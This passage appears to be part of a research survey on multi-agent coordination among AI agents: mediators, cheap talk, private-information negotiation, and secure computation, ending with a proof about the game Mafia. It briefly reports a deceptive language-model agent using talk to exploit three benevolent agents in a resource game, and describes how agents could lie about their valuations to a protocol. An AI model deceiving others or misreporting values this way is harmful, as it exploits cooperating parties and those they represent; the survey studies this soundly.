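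The result was different in a four-player game in which agents either harvested a shared resource or worked to maintain it. When one deceptive agent played with three benevolent ones, talk raised the deceptive agent's average payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered the others' from 2.14 to 1.38. Secure computation could not have stopped this, because it does not bind players to their promises.

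### AI agents with a mediator

A mediator that only gives recommendations cannot produce cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is better whatever the other player does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore let agents delegate their choice to a mediator that acted for them under a published rule. For example, the mediator could cooperate if both players delegated and defect if only one did. Under that rule, delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates.

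Six language models proposed rules for the mediator, voted on them and then played four games of this kind. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, they averaged 0.07 without help and 0.70 with the mediator. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored over 0.85, but GPT-4o scored 0.24 and sometimes picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable", even after recognising that delegating was the better choice. Cheap talk alone could not replace this mediator, because the players would also need a way to bind themselves to the actions it would have chosen.

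*Who Should Know What?* (2026) compares direct negotiation with a mediator's proposals in 30 simulated markets. Both agents had to accept a trade for it to take place. The mediator did best when it knew exactly how much each agent valued the goods, and came close to the largest possible gain. When the mediator had little or only rough information, direct negotiation did better because the agents could learn from each other's offers. The researchers supplied the mediator's information, so the experiment did not test whether agents would report their values honestly. The agents' goals and instructions also differed between the two arrangements.

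Agents do not necessarily exploit their private information. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), better-informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more, so they did not get better prices. This may make agents easier to coordinate for now, but a protocol that depends on this behavior could fail once someone trains or instructs an agent to bargain harder.

### Negotiation with private information

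Keeping information private can make coordination worse. In Zou, Yao and colleagues' *CalBench* (2026), agents with private calendars schedule meetings by talking, without a mediator. Agents that reveal little protect their users' privacy, but the others lack the information they need to share the inconvenience fairly. A secure computation could compare each user's inconvenience without revealing it, but the agents in this test could use only ordinary language.

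In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, Roy and Singh (2026) describe agents that keep financial data on users' own devices and use zero-knowledge proofs. They report an average negotiation success rate of 87%. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that even when the data is hidden, the pattern and timing of an agent's visible concessions can reveal its limits.

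Sakuma and colleagues avoid this leak by hiding every provisional deal. Their agents, which are lists of numbers rather than language models, send shares of these numbers to mediators. Of the three mediators, all semi-honest, one proposes changes and the other two compute on the shares. If those two collude, they can recover all the private information.

The protocol also gives agents a reason to lie. Suppose two agents each favor a different issue, and there is room for only one. Agent 1 values its issue at 3, and agent 2 values its own at 5. If both report honestly, the protocol selects agent 2's issue, but agent 1 can get its own selected by claiming a value of 6.

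The table compares these studies with the conditions for replacing a mediator.

| Study | Private information | What the agents use | Can they disobey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorè and colleagues | None | Open messages | Yes |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Secret instructions | Open messages | Yes |
| Tewolde and colleagues | None | A mediator that acts for them | Not after delegating |
| *Who Should Know What?* | Values of goods, partly disclosed | Direct offers or a mediator's proposals | Yes, by refusing a trade |
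| Zou and colleagues | Calendars | Open messages | Not tested |
| Sakuma and colleagues | Values of issues | Secure computation by three mediators | Not modelled |

No study appears to have had AI agents fully replace a mediator by reporting private information, computing private recommendations among themselves and then deciding whether to follow them.

The closest result is a proof about the party game Mafia. In Brand's *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (2026), the players run the secure computation themselves. One player secretly belongs to the Mafia, another is a detective, and the rest are villagers. Each day the players vote someone out. Each night the Mafia member eliminates someone, and the detective then investigates one player.

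The players first use a secure computation to exchange messages without revealing who sent each one. The detective's message contains a randomly ordered list of the other players, split into encrypted shares. The group votes out players from the front of this list, revealing one name at a time, while the detective investigates from the back. The villagers therefore never vote out the detective or someone the detective has already cleared, and the Mafia member does not learn who the detective is.

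Brand proves that this strategy and random killing by the Mafia member form a Nash equilibrium, assuming that the cryptography is secure. The computation needs an honest majority, which lasts as long as the game does because the Mafia wins as soon as that majority is gone. The proof covers only games with one Mafia member. With two, one could pose as the detective while the other posed as a villager, and the best strategy is still unknown.
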